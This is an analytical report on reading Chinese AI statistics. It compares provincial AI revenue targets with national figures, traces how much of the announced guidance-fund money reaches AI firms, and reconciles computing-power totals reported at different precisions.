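Zhejiang's growth targets are lower than the growth it already reports. Raising revenue from 713.1 billion yuan in 2025 to 1 trillion in 2027 requires growth of 18 per cent a year, and reaching 1.2 trillion in 2030 requires 11 per cent a year from 2025. Reported revenue grew by 20 per cent in 2025 and by 23.6 per cent in the first five months of 2026. At 20 per cent a year, Zhejiang would pass its 2030 target in 2028. Whatever inflates Zhejiang's figures is therefore in the amount of revenue it reports rather than in its growth targets.

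That conclusion assumes that the 2025 figure and the targets measure the same thing, which may not be quite true. Jiemian describes the targets as revenue from "large-scale enterprises", a statistical category for firms above a certain size, which for manufacturers means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. The briefing on 2025 revenue mentions no threshold. If the 713.1 billion includes small firms and the targets exclude them, Zhejiang needs to grow a little faster than 18 per cent. Small firms usually bring in little of an industry's revenue, so the difference is unlikely to change the conclusion.

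Beijing is the opposite case. China News Service's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives a 2026 target 22 per cent above the estimate for 2025. Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) reports a goal of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years. If Beijing only just meets its 2026 target, it will need to grow by 82 per cent in 2027 to reach that goal. The larger figure is also supposed to cover only the core industry, whereas the 550 billion covers "the AI industry". The annual target looks like what officials expect to achieve, rather than an aspiration like the trillion.

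Guangdong falls in between. Its core AI industry grew from 26 billion yuan in 2017 to almost 180 billion in 2023, or 38 per cent a year (China Securities Journal, 2024). It now needs to grow 21 per cent a year to reach 440 billion in 2027, about half the rate it reported for 2025.

### Which firms count as AI

Wide definitions probably explain most of the amount by which the provincial total exceeds the national figure. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) describes how such a definition works in practice. Zhu and He work at a university in Zhejiang, and Geng at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics. The paper's appendix catalogues Zhejiang's core AI industry, so its method is probably close to the one behind the province's figures.

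One classification divides the core AI industry into computing power services, data services, algorithm models and intelligent terminals. It counts some industries whole, so every firm with one of their industry codes belongs to the core AI industry. Under computing power, these industries include integrated-circuit design and manufacturing, and basic software. Under data services, they include e-books and online music, films and games. Under intelligent terminals, they include makers of drones, industrial robots and household robots.

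A factory that makes chips for washing machines has the same industry code as one that makes AI accelerators, so a method that uses these codes counts both as core AI firms.

For firms outside the catalogue, the statisticians search the description of each firm's main business for 110 keywords, which include "deep learning" but also "computer", "database", "blockchain", "computer programming" and "wearable products". Government departments then confirm which of the matching firms belong. Zhu and colleagues describe no step for separating a firm's AI sales from its other sales. If a camera maker sells 10 billion yuan of cameras a year, and only 1 billion of that is AI equipment, adding the firm to the list would seem to add the full 10 billion to the AI industry.

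A company can be counted as an AI firm without changing what it makes. It may rewrite its business description to qualify for AI subsidies, and the department that checks the list of AI firms is often responsible for meeting the province's AI target. Hardware makers are the largest source of such firms. Hubei's target of 350 billion yuan is part of a plan that covers optical chips, the metaverse, self-driving cars and low-altitude flight, and that aims to make Wuhan, the provincial capital, the "World Storage Capital". Memory chip makers could meet much of that target with products they already sell.

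Average revenue per firm gives a rough idea of how broadly each province defines its AI industry. The national average is 194 million yuan, from 1.2 trillion yuan across 6,200 companies. Beijing's average is about 180 million and Guangdong's about 150 million, while Zhejiang's, using its 2026 count of firms, is about 345 million. Guangdong makes more than 40 per cent of China's smartphones and industrial robots, so it has at least as many large hardware firms as Zhejiang, but it reports less than half the revenue from almost the same number of firms. Zhejiang may have bigger firms, or its count may leave out small ones, but a broader definition that includes whole manufacturers fits the figures better. At the national average, Zhejiang's 2,065 firms would earn about 400 billion yuan.

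Adding companies to the list of AI firms can also distort growth figures. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on "Region A", where core AI revenue rose by 11.6 per cent in 2024 and the number of firms by 14.7 per cent, so average revenue per firm fell by almost 3 per cent. The published totals would be the same whether the added firms were young AI companies or older ones that officials had just reclassified. Total profit fell by 2.1 per cent, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to heavy spending on research.

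CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other on how to identify an AI company. Chongqing's plan shows how early this work is. It gives 2025 baselines for computing power and the number of AI companies, but leaves the baseline for the "intelligent economy core industry" blank. The Chongqing government promises to build the statistical system for that industry during the plan, so it set the industry's target of 250 billion yuan before it could measure the starting point.

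### One sale in several totals

Even with a common definition, revenue would not add up across provinces, because large firms operate in several of them. Suppose a company based in Beijing has sales of 10 billion yuan, of which a subsidiary in Zhejiang makes 4 billion. If Beijing's officials use the group's consolidated accounts and Zhejiang's use the subsidiary's, together they report 14 billion. Provinces compete for the regional offices that can lead to this double counting. Under Liaoning's plan, for example, officials are to encourage leading AI companies to open regional headquarters and research centres in the province. Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI revenue provinces count twice in this way. Computing capacity can also be counted twice, since a centre's owner and its host can each report the same machines.

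Adding up firms' revenue counts the same product at each step of a supply chain. Suppose a Shanghai chip designer sells 1 billion yuan of chips to a server maker in Shandong, which sells the servers for 1.5 billion to a cloud company in Beijing, which rents them out for 2 billion. The three firms have combined revenue of 4.5 billion yuan, but final customers paid only 2 billion. Value added, the measure used in GDP, avoids this double counting by subtracting what each firm buys from other firms.

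In 2025 Beijing's information and software industry had revenue of more than 3.7 trillion yuan and value added of 1.2 trillion, about a third as much, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Information and Software Industry Revenue* (2026). Comparing an AI industry's revenue with GDP therefore overstates its contribution to the economy. Chen's article gives Guangdong's 2025 target of 300 billion yuan as 2.3 per cent of the province's GDP. If the 300 billion is sales, and value added is the same share of revenue for Guangdong's AI firms as for Beijing's software firms, the industry's contribution is nearer 0.7 per cent.

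Double counting along supply chains explains less of the gap between the provinces' total and the national figure. CAICT's national figure also includes chips, models and applications, so unless its analysts subtract purchases between firms, it double counts them as the provincial figures do. Both totals would then overstate output by a similar proportion.

### What happened with provincial GDP

For years, China's provincial GDP figures also added up to more than the national figure. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, examines the difference. Local governments collect most of the data, and the National Bureau of Statistics knew that officials had reason to exaggerate, so it adjusted the data downwards before publishing national GDP. From the mid-2000s, these adjustments averaged about 5 per cent of GDP.

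The four economists traced the whole gap between local and national GDP to industrial output when they broke GDP down by what the economy produced, and to investment when they broke it down by spending. Industry was then about two-fifths of the economy, so a gap of 5 per cent of GDP means that the provinces together overstated industrial output by about an eighth.

The bureau's correction worked until about 2008. After that, local figures became more inflated, but the bureau kept subtracting about as much as before. The economists re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which local officials find harder to manipulate, and checked the result against other local indicators. They concluded that official national growth from then until 2016 was too high by nearly two percentage points a year.

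Starting with the figures for 2019, the bureau has compiled provincial GDP jointly with the provinces under a single method, and the provincial total has since stayed close to the national one. When it revised the 2018 figures to match the new method, it cut Tianjin's GDP by more than a quarter and Shandong's by about an eighth, and it raised Anhui's. The old errors had differed widely between provinces, and some provinces' figures had been too low.

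Provinces used broadly the same definition of GDP, and their officials had strong reasons to exaggerate, yet the sum of their GDP figures was only about 5 per cent too high, or an eighth within industry. The five leading provinces' AI figures together are roughly double CAICT's count. Misreporting may well be worse in AI, where no statistics bureau checks the returns, but it would have to be many times worse to explain the gap, so differences in definition are the more likely cause.

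The GDP case also suggests that CAICT's new standards will only partly help. A common definition should remove most of the excess, but the gap in GDP closed only when the bureau took over the calculation from the officials whose careers depended on the result.

### A base-year correction

A forecaster does not have to know why a province's figures are too high to correct for it, as long as they are too high by the same proportion in both years. If Zhejiang counts 1.8 yuan for every yuan that CAICT would count there, and does so in 2025 and in 2027, the 1.8 disappears when the target is divided by the actual. What is left is the growth that the province expects. Applying that growth to the national figure gives

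national forecast = national actual × (sum of provincial targets ÷ sum of provincial actuals),

where both sums cover the same provinces, and each province uses one definition throughout.

Zhejiang and Guangdong have core AI industry figures for 2025 and core targets for 2027. Their 2025 figures add up to 1,013 billion yuan and their 2027 targets to 1,440 billion, which is 1.42 times as much. Applying that ratio to the national core industry's 1,200 billion yuan in 2025 gives a forecast of about 1.7 trillion yuan for 2027. That is growth of 19 per cent a year, well below the 40 per cent that CAICT estimated for 2025 and the 24 per cent for 2024.

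Adding Beijing and its trillion-yuan target raises the ratio to 1.67 and the forecast to 2.0 trillion yuan. If Beijing instead grows in 2027 at the 22 per cent it plans for 2026, it will reach about 670 billion yuan, and the forecast falls to 1.73 trillion. Using Beijing's slogan rather than its working target therefore adds 270 billion yuan to the national forecast, because the correction removes inflated levels but not inflated targets.

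Multiplying the national figure by the growth in Guangdong's last target would have given an accurate forecast for 2025. In May 2024 the provincial government aimed for 300 billion yuan in 2025, 1.67 times the almost 180 billion of 2023. CAICT's figures imply a national core industry of about 726 billion yuan in 2023, and the same growth would bring it to 1.21 trillion in 2025. The ministry later reported over 1.2 trillion. Some of that accuracy is luck, since Guangdong is one province and CAICT's growth estimate allows a total nearer 1.26 trillion. Shanghai's target would have given a worse forecast, since the Shanghai government reported a 2025 total more than a third above the target.

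The correction most often fails because a baseline is missing. The table gives 2027 targets but no reported actual figures for Jiangsu, Hubei, Shandong and Liaoning, so only 60 per cent of the 4.09 trillion yuan in targets is usable. Shandong's actual figure can be inferred from its growth target, as above, but the ratio then only repeats the 30 per cent growth that the province promised. A forecaster cannot fill a gap with a figure from a different series either. For example, dividing Shandong's trillion yuan for related industries by the size of its core industry in 2025 would imply growth of more than 700 per cent in two years.

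A change of definition between the base year and the target year causes a similar error. If Zhejiang adopted CAICT's standard and restated its 2025 revenue as 400 billion yuan, a forecaster who compared that with the old target of 1 trillion would conclude that the province expected to grow by 150 per cent. The comparison is valid only if both figures use the same definition. The same error builds up more gradually when officials keep adding to the list of AI firms, because part of the targeted growth then comes from firms they expect to reclassify.

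The correction also gives most weight to the provinces that exaggerate most. Suppose two provinces each have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan. One counts everything twice and plans to grow by 20 per cent, while the other counts correctly and plans to grow by 80 per cent. Their combined planned growth is 50 per cent, but their published total would rise by only 40 per cent, from 300 to 420 billion yuan. In general, the error in the growth factor equals the covariance between the provinces' inflation (published size divided by true size) and their planned growth, divided by their average inflation, with each province weighted by its true size. Here the covariance is −0.15 and the average inflation is 1.5, so the error is −0.10.

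China's figures seem to err in the same direction. Of the three provinces with usable data, Zhejiang appears to define the AI industry most broadly and has the lowest growth target. Cutting its 2025 revenue to 400 billion yuan, and its target in proportion, raises the three-province forecast from 2.0 to about 2.1 trillion yuan. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about Beijing.

Finally, any error in the national figure carries over into the forecast. Using the 2.0 trillion yuan that another institute under the ministry gave for 2023, the Guangdong calculation would have predicted 3.3 trillion for 2025. The ratio of provincial to national figures also changes over time, as it did with GDP. The four provinces with figures together reported about 1.76 times CAICT's national total in 2024 and about 1.68 times in 2025, because the national estimate grew faster than theirs. A forecaster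 who applied the 2024 ratio to the 2025 provincial figures would have discounted them by too much.

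## From a guidance fund's announced size to money spent on AI

Provinces also announce investment funds. A base-year correction doesn't work on these because a new fund has no earlier figure to compare with its target. A forecaster instead has to trace the money from the fund's announced size to the amount that reaches AI firms.

Most of these funds are guidance funds. The government body behind one usually aims to supply 20 to 30 per cent of the fund's target size from the public budget, according to the CSET study *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). Officials call the outside investors' money "social capital". State-owned companies and state banks often supply it, although the term suggests private investors. The fund's manager then buys shares in companies, either directly or through other funds, called sub-funds.

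A city that announces a 100-yuan fund may therefore have 25 yuan of its own to invest and hope to raise the other 75.

### How much the funds raise

By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, and the funds had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 per cent. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), a longer companion study from CSET, attributes these figures to Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm. At that rate, a city that announces a 100-yuan fund, with 25 yuan of its own and 75 from outside investors, raises 43 yuan. If the city pays its 25 in full, outside investors have contributed 18, about a quarter of what it hoped for. Luong and colleagues found that funds also struggled to get money from their government sponsors, so outside investors may have contributed slightly more than that.

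Later counts range from 37 to 51 per cent of target size. Li and Ban's *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (2025) cites confirmed contributions of 6.61 trillion yuan in 2022 against targets of 12.84 trillion, and a combined target of 13 trillion by August 2024. Yang's *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (2025) gives a target of 12.19 trillion at the end of 2023 and about 4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024. *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026), a commentary by the credit-rating firm Lianhe Ratings, puts subscribed capital at 6.44 trillion in 2024.

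| Date of money figure | Combined target (trillion yuan) | Money (trillion yuan) | What the money figure covers | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 11 | 4.76 | Raised | 43% |
| 2022 | 12.84 | 6.61 | Confirmed contributions | 51% |
| Mid-2024 | 12.19 | 4.5 | Under management | 37% |
| 2024 | 13 | 6.44 | Subscribed | 50% |

The shares for 2024 are rough because the target and the money come from different counts. The 50 per cent figure refers to subscribed capital, the amount investors commit and usually pay in instalments as the manager finds companies to back. A forecaster who reads it as a paid-in rate will therefore expect too much cash.

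A Shenzhen fund that completed registration in July 2026 has a size of 10 billion yuan but initial paid-in capital of 3.94 billion, according to TrendForce's *China's Semiconductor Sector Attracts Billions in Industrial Investment Funds* (2026). That 39 per cent is a first instalment, and the partners may well pay the rest. The partners are a Shenzhen government investment company and an arm of the state-owned Agricultural Bank of China, so the fund's "social capital" comes from a state bank. The fund will invest in chip design, chipmaking equipment and materials. AI computing depends on chips, but counting the 10 billion yuan as AI investment would stretch the term.

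Announced and registered sizes can also differ. In December 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission said that three new regional venture funds were worth over 50 billion yuan each, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) reported the same month that company records showed contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, a total of about 122 billion compared with the more than 150 billion announced.

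Fundraising has also fluctuated since 2020. Institutional investors' commitments to Chinese private funds fell for the fourth year in a row in 2024, to 1.28 trillion yuan, according to *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), a market report by the data firm ZERONE and two partners. Guidance funds' commitments to other funds rose by 44 per cent to 230 billion yuan. A single Beijing fund accounted for 89 billion of that, and without it the total would have fallen from 2023. ZERONE (2025) later reported a recovery, with 2.29 trillion yuan of newly registered funds in the first eleven months of 2025, nearly 10 per cent more than a year earlier.

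### Why they fall short

Li and Ban note that by 2021 only 26 per cent of guidance funds had reached their target size. One reason was a shortage of good partners. The best venture firms can raise money without a government's help, and the terms put them off. Local governments typically expected a partner to invest in a particular place or industry, and to bring in two or three times as much private money as the government did. Weaker firms accepted the terms and then couldn't raise the money. According to one private-equity executive, rich coastal provinces could raise up to 70 per cent of a fund's target from local sources, while governments in the north might put in 10 per cent.

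Officials also change posts, and a successor gets little credit for finishing a predecessor's fund. The successor can announce a new one instead, which adds to the announced total a second time. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, set up a big-data fund with a state-backed insurance fund, which contributed 20 to 30 billion yuan in the first two years. The partners expected to attract 100 to 150 billion. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader who had championed big data, left for Chongqing in July 2017, and by 2021 Zero2IPO's database contained no investment by the fund.

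### Parent funds and sub-funds

Adding the announced sizes of a parent fund and its sub-funds counts some money twice. Shenzhen's Angel Fund of Funds is a parent fund of 10 billion yuan. By April 2024 it had backed more than 80 sub-funds that together managed over 20 billion, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. The two sizes add up to 30 billion, but the 20 billion already includes whatever the parent paid in. If the parent has placed all its money, companies can receive 20 billion and the sum is 50 per cent too high.

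Let T be the combined size of the funds that invest in companies, and let each layer of funds supply a share s of the layer below it. Adding the published sizes of two layers gives T(1 + s), and adding three gives T(1 + s + s²). If s is 30 per cent, the sum overstates T by 30 per cent for two layers and 39 per cent for three. Three layers are fairly common. For example, the regional funds that the commission announced in December 2025 sit between a national fund and the sub-funds that will pick companies.

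Planned sub-funds inflate the total further, because a government can announce them before anyone has agreed to invest. In 2026, TrendForce reported, a development zone in Wuhan announced four parent funds worth 18 billion yuan, which it planned to use to attract sub-funds of more than 100 billion by 2030. The 18 billion, pledged by local state companies, is part of the planned 100 billion, so adding the two figures to get 118 billion would count it twice.

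Double counting also crosses provincial borders. Li and Ban traced the owners of a national fund for upgrading manufacturing, which the central government set up in 2019 with about $21 billion. Beijing's state bodies held about 10 per cent, and Hubei's and Zhejiang's held about 7 per cent each. The fund then supplied 30 per cent of a sub-fund in Sichuan. A yuan that Zhejiang paid in could therefore appear in the totals for Zhejiang, the national fund and Sichuan.

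### How much of the money reaches companies

Luong and colleagues concluded that guidance funds leave much of the money they raise uninvested. Zero2IPO's data seem to support this, since only 633 of the 1,849 guidance funds in existence by 2021 had made an investment. A change to China's budget law in 2014 may partly explain why. It let higher authorities take back money that local governments had left unspent for more than two years, and according to KrASIA, local governments put unspent money into guidance funds. Money moved for that reason counts as raised, but nobody is in a hurry to invest it.

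Counting yuan rather than funds gives a very different answer. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman traced the money of 1,863 government venture funds through 6,514 intermediate funds and linked more than 90 per cent of it to particular firms. The funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is 6.4 trillion yuan, nearly all of the 6.61 trillion that guidance funds had raised by 2022.

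The two findings are compatible if the idle funds are mostly small. For example, if a third of the funds hold 90 per cent of the money and invest all of it, 90 per cent of the money reaches companies even though two-thirds of the funds have invested nothing. A spending forecast needs the share of money invested, and the number of idle funds is a poor guide to that share.

ZERONE's figures for the whole private-fund market are a rough cross-check. Between 2020 and 2024 Chinese companies raised an estimated 7.4 trillion yuan from investors, 88 per cent of the 8.5 trillion that institutions committed to funds in those years. In 2024 alone the ratio was 68 per cent. Some of the companies' money came from investors outside these funds, so the share of committed money that reached companies was probably lower in both periods.

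### How much of it goes to AI

Of the $912 billion, 23 per cent, or about $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. This category is very broad. SCCEI says it includes 1.4 million firms, far more than the number whose main business is AI. Elsewhere, SCCEI says the economists identified just over 9,000 AI firms by searching business registrations for keywords, and CAICT counts about 6,600.

ZERONE's ranking implies a smaller share. Among the sectors that guidance funds backed in 2024, AI came eighth by number of companies, behind electronics, biomedicine, manufacturing, high-end equipment, new materials, business services and vehicles. Ranking eighth means AI made up at most an eighth of the companies, or 12.5 per cent. ZERONE files each company under one sector and probably counts many AI chip firms as electronics, so its count of AI companies may be too low for some purposes. The ranking also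 counts companies rather than yuan.

### How much of it is new

Even guidance-fund money that reaches an AI firm may not increase total AI spending, if a private investor or another state fund would have supplied it anyway. State bodies and state-controlled companies accounted for 88.8 per cent of the money that institutions committed to Chinese private funds in 2024, up from 80.3 per cent in 2020. When state auditors sampled 235 guidance funds in 2016, private capital made up only 15 per cent of the money raised. Much of the money guidance funds raise has therefore only moved within the state sector. It may still be new to AI, if a state bank would otherwise have lent it to a property developer. But it isn't extra national investment, and Luong and colleagues warn that the funds can crowd out private investors.

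The case for the funds is that they can also attract private investment. Sponsors can make a risky firm more appealing by giving up part of their own return or absorbing other investors' losses, and outsiders can learn something from a government's stake in a young company that they can't easily find out for themselves. Of the 4,115 AI firms the Beraja team found with both government and private venture money, 71 per cent had the government fund invest first. Private investors were more likely to follow when the fund came from the firm's home town and invested directly, especially if the firm had produced little software. This fits the signalling explanation, because a local official's knowledge is most useful when a firm has no record to inspect.

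The funds backed AI firms with weaker software production than those that private investors chose, and by 2023 the firms' software production had grown by 500 per cent. Private-backed firms grew more slowly but still produced more in total. A low starting point inflates the percentage. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 has grown by 500 per cent, while one that goes from 10 to 40 has grown by only 300 per cent. The order of investment also doesn't prove that government funding attracted private money, since local funds must usually invest locally and may simply get to young firms first. Other evidence is similarly mixed. Li and Ban cite a study in which firms with government venture backing filed 14.9 per cent more patent applications than firms backed by other venture investors, and others in which guidance funds performed worse financially than private ones. They judge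 the funds a "good enough" solution despite their problems.

Suppose the signal from a fund's investment draws in m yuan of private money for each yuan invested, and that this money would otherwise have stayed out of AI. If the fund raises 43 per cent of its target and invests all of it, total investment is 0.43 × (1 + m) times the announced size. It equals the announced size when m is about 1.3. That ratio is plausible for a few good funds in Shenzhen or Hangzhou, but it would be surprising as a national average, given that about half of the AI firms in government portfolios had no private venture money.

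### The chain, worked once

A forecaster can put these steps together as a product:

new money for AI = announced size × share not counted twice × raised share × invested share × AI share × new share.

The table follows 100 yuan of announced size in funds of all kinds.

| Rate | Value | Basis | Yuan left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share not counted twice | 0.85 | Assumed, from Wuhan's plan (100 ÷ 118) | 85 |
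| Raised share | 0.43 | Measured, early 2020 | 37 |
| Invested share | 0.70 | Assumed, near the 2024 ratio for all private funds | 26 |
| AI share | 0.23 | Measured, with a broad definition | 5.9 |
| New share | 0.50 | Assumed | 2.9 |

About 6 of the 100 yuan reach AI-related firms, and about 3 of those yuan are new. The money arrives over the life of the fund, perhaps ten years, so the annual amounts are a tenth as large. If a fund's charter commits it to AI, the AI share might be 0.8, and about 20 yuan would then reach AI firms, 10 of them new.

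The first four rates can be checked against the Beraja team's total of 6.4 trillion yuan, which is half of the funds' combined target in 2022. Taking 23 per cent of that half gives 11 yuan for every 100 yuan targeted, compared with 6 in the table. The table's figure may therefore be too low, most likely because its invested share is too low.

The range is much wider than that gap. With low values for the five rates (0.67, 0.37, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25), 0.3 yuan of new money reaches AI for every 100 yuan announced. With high values (1, 0.51, 0.95, 0.23 and 1.5), the figure is 17 yuan, more than fifty times as much. A new share above 1 means that the fund draws in private money. The raised share, which analysts quote most, accounts for very little of the difference, since its high value is only 1.4 times its low one. The new share varies sixfold, and nobody has measured it.

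The early comparison between Tianjin's $15 billion fund and US federal research spending left out all of these steps. Even if the fund's managers had invested only in AI firms, those firms would have received about $4.5 billion at the raised and invested shares above, or $450 million a year over ten years. CSET's estimate of public research spending avoided the problem because it did not start from announced fund sizes.

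### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 change

The central government has since changed rules that affect several rates in the chain. In January 2025 the cabinet's office issued guidelines, which CSET translated as *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). Under these guidelines, managers' fees should generally depend on paid-in or invested money, so managers gain less from setting a large target that the fund never reaches. Governments should not run duplicate funds in the same field, and funds should limit the layers between a parent fund and the companies it finances. The guidelines also forbid governments from setting up funds to attract firms from elsewhere, and encourage them to reduce or drop the local investment quotas that had deterred good partners. County governments need approval from a higher level of government for any new fund.

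Four central agencies added detailed rules in January 2026. *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026) requires each province to list the industries its funds may favour, and allows changes to the list at most once a year. Local planning agencies review a fund's intended industries before it starts, and governments should adjust or merge funds that clearly overlap. Official evaluations will affect a fund's budget and whether it continues, according to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026). *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段* (2026), a commentary by the credit-rating firm Dagong, reports that the cabinet's office issued guidelines for private funds in general in June 2026. These guidelines in principle bar new government funds at county level.

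If the rules work, governments will announce fewer and smaller funds and fill more of each one. The announced total could then fall in a year when investment rises, and the 43 per cent from 2020 would be too low for a fund that starts in 2026. It is too early to measure the effect, and the rules allow exceptions, since a rich county can still apply for a fund.

The January 2026 rules also require a new fund to enter a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital, so an announcement alone does not put a fund on the list. The rules gave existing funds 20 working days to register. If officials published the register by province, with the amounts paid in, forecasters could replace the oldest measured rate in the chain with a current one.

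## From announced computing centres to computing power in use

Regions also announce computing centres, and some governments publish figures for computing power to two decimal places. But the same machines can be rated at 90 EFLOPS or more than 700, depending on how officials measure them, and a finished centre may have hardly any customers.

### What a figure in EFLOPS leaves out

Chinese computing figures are reported at two precisions: FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16, which uses 16 and is enough for most AI work. Nvidia's H100 runs about 15 times faster at FP16, so a centre with 1,000 of them has one EFLOPS at FP16 and about 0.07 at FP32. If a press release doesn't state the precision, its figure could be at either one.

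A computing power total may also include ordinary servers. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other central bodies, defines computing power as the sum of general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. It equates one EFLOPS with 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops. A province could therefore reach a target for total computing power with machines that run websites and payroll systems.

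Statisticians can measure computing power by counting either facilities or equipment. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) puts China's 2023 total at 230 EFLOPS by the facilities count and 435 EFLOPS by the equipment count. The equipment count is based on six years of server shipments, so it presumably includes machines in company offices and some that their owners have since retired.

Two centres with the same peak speed may not be equally useful. The A100, the H100's predecessor, runs at about 0.3 PFLOPS at FP16, so it takes more than 3,000 of them to match the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. The extra chips have to exchange more data, and they lose some speed waiting for one another. An EFLOPS figure also leaves out memory and the speed of data transfer, which matter more than calculation for inference (running a trained model to answer users), according to a November 2025 report by CAICT.

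Training a large model also takes thousands of chips in one cluster with fast links between them. According to CAICT, training a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) requires a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. A 100 PFLOPS centre can fine-tune or run models with up to 10 billion parameters. Ten counties with 100 PFLOPS each have one EFLOPS between them, but none could train a large model alone.

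China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to Huanqiu. One of them, China Mobile's cluster in Harbin, has 6.93 EFLOPS. If all 42 were that size, they would have about 290 EFLOPS, or 18 per cent of the country's 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. The real share is probably higher because some clusters are much larger. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reports that operators have started using the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

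Links between centres might eventually make cluster size matter less. CAICT describes a trial in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95 per cent of the speed of a single cluster. But China Unicom ran the test itself, on its own network, and joining up county centres with different chips would be harder.

### The national goal of 300 EFLOPS

The ministry's 2023 plan aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 per cent, or 105 EFLOPS. Later official figures look far higher.

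| Date | EFLOPS | What officials counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 | All computing power | FP32 |
| End of 2024 | 90 | Intelligent computing, part of the 280 | FP32, by implication |
| March 2025 | 748 | Intelligent computing | Not given |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent computing | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent computing | FP16 |
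| June 2026 | 2,400 | Intelligent computing | Not given |

The 2024 total and its precision come from the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). The 90 EFLOPS figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), which cites the industry ministry, and the March 2025 figure comes from a Digital China Summit (2025) page. A vice minister announced the 788 EFLOPS without stating a precision, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and CAICT later labelled the same number FP16. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported the ministry's count for June 2026, and Xinhua (2026) separately gave its precision. The higher count for that month comes from the head of a national data institute, quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026).

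Between the end of 2024 and March 2025, intelligent computing apparently rose more than eightfold, from 90 to 748 EFLOPS. Nobody can install chips that fast, so the ministry almost certainly switched from counting in FP32 to FP16. Gu, a Chinese reporter, wrote that IDC and Inspur put the country's intelligent computing at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, eight times the official figure for that year, which supports this explanation.

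At that ratio of eight, the 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in the 2025 goal would be about 840 EFLOPS at FP16. China was slightly short of this in June 2025, with 788, and had nearly double it by December, with 1,590. Comparing the raw numbers would suggest that China had reached two and a half times the goal by June 2025 and seven times the goal a year later. The conversion is approximate because the ratio between the two speeds varies from chip to chip and is nearer 15 for an H100.

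The plan was a decent forecast when measured in its own units. It set goals of 220 EFLOPS for 2023 and 260 for 2024, and officials counted 230 and 280.

Mixed units also produce wrong shares. The Digital China Summit page gives the 748 EFLOPS as 35 per cent of the country's total computing power. That would put the total above 2,100 EFLOPS, more than seven times the official total of three months earlier. The page seems to pair an FP16 quantity with an FP32 share.

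Even the FP16 series contains an unexplained jump. Intelligent computing capacity grew by 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, then doubled in the next six months. The June and December figures come from different agencies, but that explains little of the jump, because the two official counts differed by only 10 per cent in June 2026. Chinese firms may have built that fast, or the agencies may have started counting centres they had missed. A forecaster who extends the trend should allow for both possibilities.

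### Provincial computing figures

| Region | EFLOPS | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guizhou | over 150 | 2025 | All computing power, over 90% intelligent |
| Shanghai | 100 | July 2025 | Intelligent computing |
| Jiangsu | 88.29 | End of 2025 | All computing power, of which 65.51 intelligent |
| Shenzhen | over 62 | March 2025 | Intelligent computing, built and under construction |
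| Beijing | over 33 | End of 2024 | Intelligent computing |

The figures for Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing come from city agencies that CAICT cites, Guizhou's from China Daily, and Jiangsu's from the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

Simply adding the table's figures gives about 433 EFLOPS, but that total mixes dates up to a year apart, two kinds of computing and two stages of construction. Counting only intelligent computing lowers it to roughly 396, about a quarter of the national figure for the end of 2025. By contrast, revenue figures from just three provinces exceeded the national revenue total. Anhui's goal of more than 48 EFLOPS does not belong in the sum because it is capacity the province hopes to have.

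The Guizhou and Jiangsu figures are given without a precision, but FP16 is much more likely for both. At FP32, Jiangsu's 65.51 EFLOPS would equal almost three-quarters of the country's intelligent computing a year earlier. In Guizhou, total computing power nearly tripled in 2025, so operators added about 100 EFLOPS, while investment in computing facilities exceeded 22 billion yuan. That is about 220,000 yuan per PFLOPS, not far from the 300,000 yuan per chip that the Hubei company budgeted for its H200 servers. At FP32, the same addition would have needed several times as many chips, which 22 billion yuan would not have covered, although tenants may have bought some chips that the investment figure leaves out.

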